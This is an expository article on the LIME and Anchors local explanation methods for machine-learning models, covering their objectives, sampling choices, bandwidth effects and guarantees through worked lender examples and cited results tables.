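# Local surrogate explanations: what weighted linear fits and precision-constrained rules optimise, and what each guarantees

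## What a local surrogate explanation is and what it optimises

A local surrogate explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves around one particular input, using something much simpler than the model, usually a short list of weights or an if-then rule. The two methods that defined the approach are LIME, which fits a weighted linear function, and Anchors, which searches for a rule. Both treat the model as a black box, relying only on the outputs it returns for the inputs they submit. They therefore apply equally to a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a supplier's system accessed through an interface.

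People want explanations of single predictions mostly for practical reasons. A borrower whose application fails wants to know about that decision, not about the model's average behaviour. The law has begun to recognise this interest, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an existing right to an explanation. Explanations can also help developers find faults that an accuracy score does not reveal. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words that mattered, though none of them has anything to do with religion.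 "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, which the researchers collected separately.

### From one input to many altered copies

A model's output does not show which parts of the input produced it. Finding out requires changing the input and querying the model again. Local methods do this many times, changing different parts of the input each time, and then summarise how the outputs change. The working assumption is that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be simple enough to summarise near one input.

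The model is f, and the input being explained, called the instance, is x. The explanation describes x in terms of *interpretable features*, which are components a person can recognise, such as words in a text, patches of an image or ranges of values in a table. The model may compute with different quantities. For example, a text classifier may use embeddings (long vectors of numbers that represent words) while its explanation refers only to the presence or absence of the words. Each altered copy z of the instance has a code z′, with a 1 for every interpretable feature the copy keeps as in x and a 0 for every one it changes. The code for the instance is all ones.

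The *perturbation distribution* D is the probability distribution from which a method draws the altered copies. It determines how often each combination of kept and changed features occurs, and how features are changed. For an image, LIME greys out the patches it removes, while Anchors lays another picture over them, and a model may respond quite differently to the two. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all such methods make assumptions. They conclude that LIME's main assumption is its choice of D, which determines the neighbourhood that counts as local. An explanation is therefore incomplete unless D is given with it.

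The *surrogate* is the simple model or rule that stands in for f near x, and its *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match those of f on the altered copies. LIME and Anchors differ mainly in the requirements the surrogate must meet.

### Two objectives

LIME starts from a family G of simple models, in practice linear functions that add up one weight per interpretable feature. Its explanation is the member g of that family that solves

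minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each term in the sum is the squared gap between the model's output and the surrogate's output for one sampled copy, multiplied by a weight π(z) that shrinks as the copy moves away from x. This weight is the *proximity kernel*, π(z) = exp(−distance²/(2ν²)), and the *bandwidth* ν sets how fast it falls; the LIME paper writes σ² where this formula has 2ν². The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In the paper's text experiments it is zero for up to K non-zero weights and infinite beyond that, so the explanation can contain at most K words. LIME therefore fits a short list of weights to reproduce the model's outputs as closely as possible on average, with near copies counting for more than distant ones.

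*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) writes both LIME and KernelSHAP as a weighted squared error plus a penalty. KernelSHAP uses different weights, chosen so that the minimiser gives Shapley values (a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added). Later variants of LIME, including GLIME, CALIME and USLIME, keep the local fit but change the sampling.

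LIME's inventors moved from weights to rules because they saw that people could misapply the weights. Suppose a sentiment model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the explanation gives "not" a positive weight. That weight may be right for this sentence and wrong for the next, and the list of weights doesn't show where it stops applying. Later in 2016, the workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed aLIME, short for Anchor LIME, which returned a rule instead. One of its rules for a model of personal income was that the model would almost always predict "at most $50,000" for anyone without education beyond high school, whatever their other characteristics.

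Two quantities describe such a rule A. Its *precision*, prec(A), is the probability that f gives the same prediction as for x when the copies come from D restricted to inputs that satisfy A. Its *coverage*, cov(A), is the probability that a draw from D satisfies A at all. aLIME looked for the rule with the fewest conditions whose precision reached a set level, 95% in most of its experiments. Two years later, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, kept the requirement on precision and put coverage in the place of length. Among the rules that hold for x, the method tries to solve

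maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the required precision, and an *anchor* is a rule that holds for x and has precision of at least τ. A rule's precision is a fixed number, but the method has to estimate it from a random sample. The constraint therefore includes an outer probability, and δ is the allowed probability of judging the precision wrongly. With unlimited sampling, the constraint would be prec(A) ≥ τ. Anchors looks for the rule that applies to as many inputs as possible while the prediction stays the same in at least a fraction τ of the cases where the rule applies. For the film review, the words "not" and "bad" together form an anchor at τ = 0.95.

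The objective has to include coverage because precision alone is too easy to satisfy. A rule that lists every feature of x has precision 1 but is nearly useless, since almost no other input satisfies it. Koriche and colleagues make this point against Anchors, noting that the precision threshold can always be reached but the method gives no guarantee about how long the resulting rule will be.

They also use a hypothetical loan approval to illustrate how requiring certainty can make an explanation longer. A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. In their example, a sufficient reason might need six conditions, covering account age, citizenship, income, debt, credit history and employment. If the lender tolerates exceptions, two conditions could be enough: income of at least $65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income.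 In that case, 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions would get a different decision. Anchors also allows exceptions, and τ sets how many.

The same paper names the errors that the two objectives control. *Fidelity error* is the average squared gap between the surrogate and the model over all draws from D. *Relevance error* is the average gap between the model's outputs and its output for x, over only those draws that are indistinguishable from x under the explanation. For a rule and a yes-or-no model, relevance error is one minus precision. LIME's objective is a form of fidelity error with extra weighting by distance, and Anchors' constraint limits relevance error. A low error of one kind does not guarantee a low error of the other. A linear surrogate can track the model well on average without identifying any region where the prediction is stable, and a rule with precision 0.98 gives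 no information about the model's outputs on inputs that break the rule.

### A lender with three conditions

In an example small enough to check by hand, a lender's model approves an applicant who has a stable income (a) and either a guarantor (b) or collateral (c), or both. The model is f = a AND (b OR c), with output 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The applicant to be explained has all three features, so x = (1, 1, 1) and f(x) = 1. The explainer has no access to the formula and can only submit altered applications. Each perturbation removes each feature independently with probability 1/2, so the eight possible cases each have probability 1/8.

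| Stable income (a) | Guarantor (b) | Collateral (c) | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |

Removing either the guarantor or the collateral alone leaves the approval in place, but removing both reverses it. Changing one feature at a time would therefore make both seem irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared LIME with a simpler procedure that removed features greedily. The simpler procedure did much worse on decision trees because changing one feature often had no effect on the prediction. Drawing copies that differ from x in several features at once avoids the problem, but the effects of those features must then be separated.

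With eight cases, we can query the model on all of them, weight each case by its probability, and get the *target*, the explanation that unlimited sampling would give. This is rarely possible outside toy examples. A text of 50 words has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of kept and changed words, so practical methods query a sample and return an *estimate* of the target.

### Three questions behind the word "guarantee"

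Papers on these methods use "guarantee" freely. The word can refer to how close the estimate is to its target, what the target implies about the model, or whether a person can rely on the explanation for a new input, and a guarantee about one of these does not extend to the others.

How close an explanation comes to its target depends on sampling. Two LIME runs on the same applicant with different random draws will give somewhat different weights, and the size of the difference depends on the number of queries. The δ in the Anchors constraint limits the chance that an unlucky sample makes a poor rule look precise. *ABLE* (2025), a paper on building local models from pairs of adversarial examples, lists stability as a requirement, meaning that a new sampling seed should not produce a significantly different explanation. More queries can reduce this sampling error, and statistics gives usable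 bounds on it.

More queries can reduce estimation error, but they do not establish what the target implies about the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations as simplified models that an analyst fits to a system's answers, distinguishes estimation error from several other failures: even the best explanation of the permitted form may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the method may measure a different quantity from the one the analyst's claim is about. LIME's best linear fit may be poor whenever the model is strongly non-linear close to x, as the method's inventors acknowledged from the start.

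Günther and colleagues assume that the explainer computes every quantity exactly. They compare two sets of functions: those that agree with f on the prediction for x, and those that agree on the prediction and also admit the same explanation. They call an explanation informative if the second set has strictly lower Rademacher complexity, which measures the capacity to fit random labels. This definition rules out some faithful explanations, such as "the output is f(x)", which adds nothing to the prediction. They prove that SHAP explanations, which assign Shapley values, and anchors are both uninformative when all we know about the model is that it is a decision tree, and that both become informative when the tree has small depth.

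This is a severe standard, but statements about a rule's average precision still hold. If a rule has precision 0.98, then 98% of the draws that satisfy it keep the prediction, however complicated the model is. The result undercuts using that average to infer the model's behaviour at other particular points, unless something else is known about how complicated the model can be. An auditor would want to make that inference, but it needs an assumption that black-box queries alone do not provide.

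Whether a person can rely on an explanation also depends on who reads it and which inputs they will meet in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues measure this reliance as human precision, the fraction of people's confident predictions about the model's behaviour that are correct. They write that anchors communicate a model's behaviour in a way that "virtually guarantees correct understanding", but they support this claim with a study of 26 users, not a theorem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* places usability outside its statistical framework because studying usability means studying what people understand rather than how well the explanation matches the system.

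New inputs may also come from a distribution other than D. The lender's perturbations give an applicant who has collateral but neither a stable income nor a guarantor the same probability, 1/8, as an applicant with all three features. Among the people who apply next month, the first profile may be rare and the second common. A precision computed correctly under the coin flips can then be too high or too low as a forecast for those applicants.

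## Choosing the features and the perturbations

The lender example gave every feature an even chance of removal. That choice was arbitrary, and a different one produces a different explanation. *GLIME* (2023) writes LIME's objective for unlimited samples as an average over the perturbation distribution:

minimise E[π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²] + penalty, where z comes from D

D therefore helps define the best surrogate, along with the model and the kernel, so querying the model more times cannot make up for a poor choice of D.

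Suppose the explainer keeps each of the applicant's three features with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. If we leave out the kernel, and D selects the features independently, a feature's weight in the best linear fit is the model's average output over copies that keep the feature minus its average output over copies that don't.

| | Keep with probability 0.5 | Keep with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
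| Weight of stable income | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Weight of guarantor | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Weight of collateral | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Precision of the rule "stable income" | 0.75 | 0.99 |

With even odds, keeping the guarantor raises the approval rate from 25% to 50%. With the higher odds, it raises the rate only from 81% to 90%, because the collateral is usually still present and can replace the guarantor. The rule also changes. At τ = 0.95, a stable income alone is an anchor with the higher odds, but with even odds Anchors has to add the guarantor or the collateral. All these figures use the full list of eight cases, so the differences are not due to sampling error.

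### Ranges of values

Exact values of a numerical feature such as income rarely recur, so both methods divide numerical features into ranges before they explain a prediction from a table. According to LIME's documentation, the default cuts are quartiles, which put a quarter of the training data in each range. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a mathematical analysis of the default software, explains that LIME then picks one of the four ranges for each feature with equal probability and draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the edges of that range. LIME samples each feature separately, so the samples lose any correlation between features in the training data.

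A feature's code is 1 if the new value falls in the same range as the instance's value, which happens a quarter of the time. With 12 numerical features, a copy therefore matches the instance's range on only three of them on average.

The samples also depend on the instance only through its ranges. Suppose two applicants earn $56,000 and $79,000, both incomes fall in the same quartile, and all their other features match. LIME's target weights for the approval score are then the same for both applicants, even if the lender's cut-off is $65,000 and only one of them gets the loan. The explanation describes a box of inputs around the applicant, and the weights don't show changes in the model's behaviour inside that box.

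Ranges cause a related problem for rules because they don't fix a feature's exact value. Even a rule that lists every feature can therefore have precision below 1, and it is possible that no rule reaches the required precision. The documentation for Alibi, an open-source library that includes a version of Anchors, describes this case. When this happens, Alibi returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that failed, so users have to check the reported precision before calling the result an anchor.

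### Words

Text is already divided into words, but LIME and Anchors count them differently. In LIME, a feature is a distinct word, however often it occurs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the procedure for a document with d distinct words. LIME draws a number s from 1 to d, with all values equally likely, then removes every occurrence of s distinct words chosen at random. A fair number of the resulting copies are close to the original. For a text with 50 distinct words, one copy in ten loses five of them or fewer. If LIME instead flipped a fair coin for each distinct word, only about two copies in a billion would be that close.

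Removing a word can mean deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder for unknown words, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) does in its analysis of LIME. The choice doesn't change the output of a classifier that only counts known words, but a model that uses word order receives a shorter sentence after deletion and a sentence with gaps after replacement. The perturbations can also depend on the software version. LIME's *Releases* page lists an update that switched tabular sampling to the truncated Gaussian and a later one that let users choose the text that replaces a removed word.

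The published Anchors method differs from the released software. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, favouring similar words, so that the copies remain coherent sentences of the same length. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) found in *A Sea of Words* that the official release lacks this option. By default, each word outside the rule is replaced by the placeholder with probability 1/2.

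The code arrives at that probability indirectly. To make n copies, it takes each word outside the rule in turn and draws a number k from a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/2. It then removes the word from k copies chosen at random. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to flipping an independent fair coin for each such word in each copy. The chance of drawing k is C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n, and the chance of then picking one particular set of k copies is 1/C(n, k). The product is 1/2ⁿ, the probability that n fair coin flips land in exactly that pattern.

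Anchors removes each occurrence of a word independently with probability 1/2, so a word that occurs often can drop out of the explanation. Suppose a model predicts "positive" whenever a review contains the word "good", and the review being explained contains it five times. A copy loses all five with probability 1/32. A rule that doesn't mention "good" therefore has precision 31/32, about 0.97, and counts as an anchor at τ = 0.95. LIME removes all five together in about half of its copies, so its fit gives "good" nearly all the weight. Lopardo and colleagues prove that Anchors can leave out a decisive word that occurs often enough.

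### Image patches

For images, both methods first cut the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour or brightness. The position of the cuts affects the weights. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) applied LIME to a simple detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape is bright. When the shape lay across p patches, each patch received a weight of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, which is 1 for a shape inside one patch and 1/8 for a shape spread over four. The weight is lower with four patches because the detector needs all of them, and only one in eight of the perturbed copies that keep a given patch also keeps the other three.

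LIME flips a fair coin to decide whether to keep each patch, and by default it fills a removed patch with the patch's own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that if this colour closely resembles the original patch, removal hardly changes the image, and the patch can get a weight near zero even though the model relies on it. A patch of clear blue sky, for example, is likely to resemble its average colour. Users can instead fill every removed patch with one fixed colour, but some patches may resemble that colour too.

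For images, Anchors lays another picture over the patches outside the rule, which produces a distribution that Ribeiro and colleagues call "quite unrealistic". In their example, a network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when parts of the dog appeared underwater, in the sky or with a human body. They concluded that features people would think essential to a beagle, such as its legs, matter less to the network's prediction. Grey patches would not have tested this, because they remove information without adding anything that could suggest another answer. A rule's precision under one kind of fill therefore can't be used to predict its precision under the other.

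### Features that move together

All the LIME schemes for tables change each feature independently, which can produce impossible inputs. Suppose a lender records whether applicants own a home and whether they have a mortgage, which only homeowners can have. In the training data, 60% own a home and 40% have a mortgage. For categorical features like these, LIME draws each value independently at these frequencies, so about 16% of the copies will combine a mortgage with no home.

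| Owns a home | Has a mortgage | Share of real applicants | Share of independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 24% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 36% |
| No | No | 40% | 24% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 16% |

The model approves homeowners and refuses people with neither a home nor a mortgage. The applicant being explained has both, and the candidate rule is "has a mortgage". Among real applicants the rule has precision 1, since everyone with a mortgage owns a home. Among the independent samples, its precision depends on how the model classifies the impossible 16% who have a mortgage but no home. If the model refuses them, precision falls to 24/40, or 0.6, and the rule is no longer an anchor.

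If the model approves them, precision stays at 1 but the linear weights change. A fit to real applicants without a kernel gives weights of 1 for the home and 0 for the mortgage, while a fit to the independent samples gives 0.6 and 0.4. In both cases the explanation changes because of the model's outputs for people who don't exist. A model may behave differently on unrealistic perturbations than on real inputs, so an explanation based on such perturbations can misdescribe the model's behaviour in practice. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) considers this mismatch a main reason why such methods can give overconfident results.

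The lower precision of 0.6 is still useful if the model refuses the impossible applicants, because it then shows that the model is responding to home ownership alone and that a mortgage by itself doesn't secure approval. A developer would learn more about which column the model uses from the independent samples, but forecasting decisions about real applicants requires the real distribution.

Tabular Anchors uses real data, which only partly solves the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features in the rule and copy all the others together from one row of a validation dataset. The copied features are then consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the features in the rule. If they can come from any row, 60% of the copies with a mortgage will own a home, and precision is again 0.6. Using only rows that already satisfy the rule restores precision to 1, but a long rule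 may leave very few rows.

### The cost of better samples

One remedy is to draw each new value conditionally on the values already changed. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a case study on poverty estimation, does this to avoid generating impossible households. The researchers had to specify the dependencies themselves, and did so mainly for features such as age and sex that correlate with many others. CALIME instead learns causal relationships from a reference dataset, which the user may not have. In the experiments in *ABLE*, CALIME took 52 to 65 seconds per explanation on average, against 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. Adding a little noise to the input also changed CALIME's lists of the five most important features much more than LIME's, with an average overlap of 0.435 for CALIME and 0.878 for LIME, where 1 means identical lists.

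For text, Alibi can use a language model to fill in masked words. It can fill them all in one pass, which ignores how the new words fit together, or one after another, which is slower. A faster setting reuses each masked sentence for several samples, which makes the samples less varied.

For images, a generative model can fill the gaps with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) made only this change to LIME in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Input Features Using Generative Models*. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) did the same with a newer infilling model in *Inpainting Insights* and called the result LILI. In one of their examples, a photograph of a sticking plaster, LILI ranked the plaster as the most important patch, while LIME failed to do so with any of eight fixed fills. They also measured the distance between altered and real images in an image network's representation.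 The distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME's average colours and 56.5 for the older infilling model, so generated content is not necessarily more realistic than a flat patch.

LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, against 4.4 for LIME, and its rankings agreed slightly less from one run to the next (0.852 against 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement). Lindl and colleagues suggest that agreement was lower partly because the content of a filled patch depends on which other patches are missing. The infilling model can also restore what was removed. When the researchers masked three rose hips but left traces at the edges, the model redrew them from the traces. Widening the mask by 8 pixels prevented this, but wider masks also cover parts of neighbouring patches, which makes each weight harder to interpret.

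*ABLE*, short for Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation, looks for points close to the model's decision boundary, where the prediction flips. If the instance is far from the boundary, nearly all the samples around it may get the same prediction and reveal little about what would change it. ABLE adds bounded Gaussian noise to the instance and, from each resulting point, searches for a small change that flips the prediction. From there, it searches for a small change that restores it. This gives a pair of points on either side of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic model, a linear model whose output is a probability, to all the pairs.

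Across six datasets and three neural networks, the best version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.906 and LIME had 0.502, where 1 means a perfect match with the model's outputs. But the researchers scored ABLE on samples from its own neighbourhood, a small region around the instance, and LIME on samples from its own sampling scheme, so the scores don't show which surrogate would match the model better on the same points.

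Three of the four versions of ABLE, including the best one, also need the model's gradients, which a user with only query access doesn't have. The fourth needs only queries, and it had an average R² of 0.831 and took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation. ABLE also doesn't make the inputs more realistic. Its experiments turned categories into numbers before adding noise, so a perturbed input can have a value that falls between two categories.

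## Fitting a weighted linear model around the instance

With the features and the perturbation distribution in place, LIME has to turn several thousand model outputs into a handful of weights. It does this in five steps:

1. Draw N altered copies of the instance and record the code of each.
2. Query the model on every copy. For a classifier, f is usually the probability of one class, and each class gets its own explanation.
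3. Give each copy a weight from the proximity kernel.
4. Choose K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Fit a linear function of those K features by weighted least squares and report its weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies and ten features in their simulated experiments. The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. On a laptop, they explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree forest in under 3 seconds using 5,000 copies, while explaining a prediction from an image network took about 10 minutes.

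The kernel in step 3 still gives distant copies substantial weight. For tables, the software measures distance on the codes, so a copy in which k features have left their ranges gets the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)). An income one dollar past the edge of its range counts the same as an income three times as large. With d features, the default bandwidth ν is √(0.75d) according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and 0.75√d according to Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. A copy that shares no range with the instance then has a weight of 0.51 or 0.41, respectively, compared with 1 for a copy that shares them all. For images, the default is a cosine distance with ν = 0.25, and a copy with half its patches removed has a weight of 0.50. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that LIME's default neighbourhood is too wide to be truly local.

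### Choosing K features

Step 4 is a shortcut for choosing the K features whose best linear fit has the smallest weighted error. The direct way to find them is to fit every possible set of K features, but a text with 50 distinct words has about 10 billion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues call the exact problem intractable. In its general form it is NP-hard, and no known algorithm avoids this combinatorial growth in every case.

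The Lasso replaces the limit on the number of features with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. A large enough penalty makes every weight zero. As the penalty decreases, features enter the fit, and LIME stops when there are K of them. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected features, so step 5 refits the model on those features without the penalty.

Correlations between features make it hard to choose the best K. If D changes each feature independently and with the same probability, and the kernel works on the codes, the features stay uncorrelated under the weighting. With unlimited samples, the best K features are then those with the largest weights in the full fit, and refitting leaves their weights unchanged. In the lender example, K = 1 gives stable income a weight of 0.75, and K = 2 adds either the guarantor or the collateral. Those two are interchangeable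 in the model, so which one the applicant reads about depends on chance in the sampling. Text sampling and the more realistic sampling schemes for tables correlate the features, so the Lasso can miss the best set.

### The target of the fit

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* works out what the weights would be with unlimited samples. The analysis covers the released software with feature selection switched off, and assumes numerical features, a model with bounded outputs and an instance inside the range of the training data. It leaves out the software's small ridge penalty on the sum of squared weights, which makes almost no difference at the default 5,000 samples unless the kernel weights are tiny.

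When the bandwidth is large and each feature has p ranges, the target weight of feature j is

p/(p − 1) · (E[f, given that j stays in its range] − E[f])

The overall mean E[f] includes the copies in which feature j is kept, which are a fraction 1/p of the total. The factor p/(p − 1) corrects for that overlap, so the weight is again the mean output with the feature kept minus the mean output with it changed. At smaller bandwidths, both means become kernel-weighted, and the factor becomes pc/(pc − 1), where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)·exp(−1/(2ν²)).

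When each feature is equally likely to be kept or removed, p is in effect 2, and Garreau and Mardaoui derive the matching formula for images, with a factor of 2. The lender approves 3/8 of all copies, 3/4 of those with a stable income and 1/2 of those with a guarantor. The formula therefore gives weights of 2 × (3/4 − 3/8) = 0.75 for income and 2 × (1/2 − 3/8) = 0.25 for the guarantor, which match those already given for even odds. The intercept is −0.25, and R² is about 0.73.

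### What the formula implies

Each weight is a difference between averages of f, so the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. On all eight cases the lender's rule equals ab + ac − abc. Income's weights in these three terms are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so its weight in the rule is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, as before. Similarly, the explanation of a random forest that averages its trees is the average of the trees' explanations. An error of at most 0.01 in every output changes each weight by at most 0.02. These properties hold when f is a score and LIME keeps the full list of weights. They can fail when LIME keeps only K features, or when f is a yes-or-no decision made by applying a cut-off to a sum.

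A feature that the model never uses gets a weight of zero if features are sampled independently, because the other features then behave the same way whether the unused one is kept or removed. If the sampling preserves real correlations, an unused feature can get a nonzero weight because it tends to occur with a combination of features that the model does use. A zero weight also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. If a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds, and each holds in half the copies, both weights are zero.

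For a linear model, LIME recovers each coefficient up to a scale factor. To get this factor, take the average sampled value in each range, then subtract the mean of the other ranges' averages from the average for the instance's range. Suppose a credit score rises by one point per $1,000 of income, and the four income ranges average $20,000, $45,000, $70,000 and $115,000. An applicant in the top range gets an income weight of 115 − 45 = 70. The weight is 10 in the third range and −23 in the second. The slope is the same in all three cases, and each weight correctly compares the applicant's range with the other three. Because each feature has its own factor, the feature with the largest weight may not have the steepest slope.

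The factor can also be zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* includes an experiment with a linear model that uses ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. Splitting each feature into five ranges instead of four brought all of the explanation's ten weights close to zero, even though the model used every feature. This happened because the instance then lay in the middle range of every feature, and the ranges on either side balanced out.

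Decision trees produce a different artefact. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only for applicants in the top income quarter and the youngest age quarter, and 0 for everyone else. An applicant in the top income quarter and the oldest age quarter gets 0, and so does everyone close to them. LIME still gives their income a weight of 0.25 at a large bandwidth, because a quarter of the copies with a top-quarter income are also in the youngest age quarter. The two researchers expect such artefacts to fade when there are many features. That seems optimistic for a single tree, since each leaf restricts only the features on its path and the others drop out of the calculation. The weight is a correct average over D, and is misleading only if read as a description of how the tree behaves near the applicant.

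LIME can nevertheless find the features a tree uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any review, then checked how many of those words LIME listed. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average for both kinds of model. They did not check the size of the weights LIME gave those words.

### What the bandwidth changes

Each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by exp(−1/(2ν²)). For the lender, copies that keep a given feature hold a share q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/(2ν²))) of the total weight. Weighting fair-coin copies this way has the same target as drawing copies that keep each feature with probability q and weighting them equally. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that any kernel can be absorbed into the perturbation distribution, so setting the bandwidth is another way of choosing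 D.

Income has weight 1 − (1 − q)², and the guarantor and the collateral each have weight q(1 − q).

| | Equal weights | ν ≈ 0.60 | ν ≈ 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted share keeping a given feature (q) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weight of stable income | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Weight of guarantor | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Weight of collateral | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Intercept | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.16 |
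| R² (kernel-weighted) | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The feature weights in the last column match those for copies that keep each feature with probability 0.9, because both fits give most of their weight to copies that still have the collateral. As the bandwidth shrinks, the feature weights approach 1, 0 and 0, the same as from removing one feature at a time. The default bandwidth for three features gives about 0.8, 0.25 and 0.25, close to the result of weighting all copies equally. Each list is correct for its own neighbourhood, and the model alone gives no reason to prefer one.

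For other models the sign can change too. If a feature's presence raises the output by 1 when two other features are both present and lowers it by 1 otherwise, its weight is 2q² − 1, which is −0.5 with equal weights, zero at ν ≈ 0.75 and 0.28 at ν ≈ 0.60. On real data, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that a feature's weight in the explanation of a wine-quality model changed sign as ν varied.

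This doesn't affect a purely linear model under the default kernel, because ν drops out of the fitted weights. It does when the kernel measures the distance between actual values, a version that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed first in *Explaining the Explainer*. They explained the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight additional features that it didn't use. At ν = 1 the two weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. At ν = 0.53 the second weight vanished while the first did not, although the model depends equally strongly on both features.

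At very small bandwidths the software returns nothing useful, because every coefficient tends to zero as ν does. The later paper states this and shows it in experiments. The zeros come from the ridge penalty, since the unpenalised formula has the limit 1, 0 and 0 for the lender. At ν = 0.1, a copy that lacks one feature has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²². Among 5,000 copies of the lender's applicant, about 1,875 lack exactly one feature, and their combined weight is less than 10⁻¹⁸. The penalty constant is 1, which is so much larger that the penalty pushes all the coefficients to zero. The paper recommends keeping ν large and describes the default as satisfactory. A large ν avoids empty explanations but gives up much of the locality.

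### What a small squared error leaves open

Minimising squared error controls an average, and the lender example shows how little that settles about single cases.

| Features present | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, ν ≈ 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Income and one other | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Income only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Guarantor and collateral | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
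| One of those two only | 0 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| None | 0 | −0.25 | −0.26 |

If a score above 0.5 means approval, the narrower surrogate approves an applicant who has only a stable income, but the lender refuses them. The surrogate with equal weights gives that applicant a score of exactly 0.5. Narrowing the kernel therefore raised R² from 0.73 to 0.87 but turned a tie into a wrong decision. This can happen because the fit treats a gap of 0.2 the same way whether or not it crosses the threshold that determines the decision.

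The weighted average squared error limits each individual error, because no case's squared error can exceed that average divided by the case's share of the total weight. The applicant with only an income has 3.2% of the weight, so the limit on that error is 0.84, which is too high to offer much reassurance. A 50-word text has about 10¹⁵ possible copies, and a typical copy's share of the weight is so small that the limit is too high to be useful.

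The surrogate may predict poorly even at the instance it is meant to explain. Garreau and von Luxburg show that its error at x generally does not approach zero however many samples LIME draws, even when f is linear. This error is hard to avoid when features are divided into ranges, because all instances in the same box share one surrogate and f may vary within the box.

The fit also doesn't specify a region where it holds, because the kernel falls off smoothly, with no cutoff distance. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. That is worth doing, but it yields one number for the whole neighbourhood and doesn't locate the errors.

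### Local samples and the link with gradients

*S-LIME* examines why LIME can return empty explanations. When Gaudel and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest trained on wine data, every weight was zero at σ = 0.1 (a ν of about 0.07). They attribute this to the order of LIME's steps. LIME draws copies that differ from the instance by whole features before it applies the kernel, so with a narrow kernel only the instance itself influences the fit.

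S-LIME draws copies that are already close to the instance and weights them equally. To do this, it allows features to be partly removed. For images, it darkens each patch to a random fraction of its brightness between 1 − σ and 1. For tables, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value instead of using ranges of values.

They compared the two methods with σ set separately for each, at the value that gave the highest average R².

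| Model and data | R², S-LIME | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 images | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| VGG16, MNIST images | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet, StarlightCurves time series | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Neural network, Compas table | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression, Compas table | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Random forest, Diabetes table | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Decision tree, Compas table | 0.34 | 0.36 |

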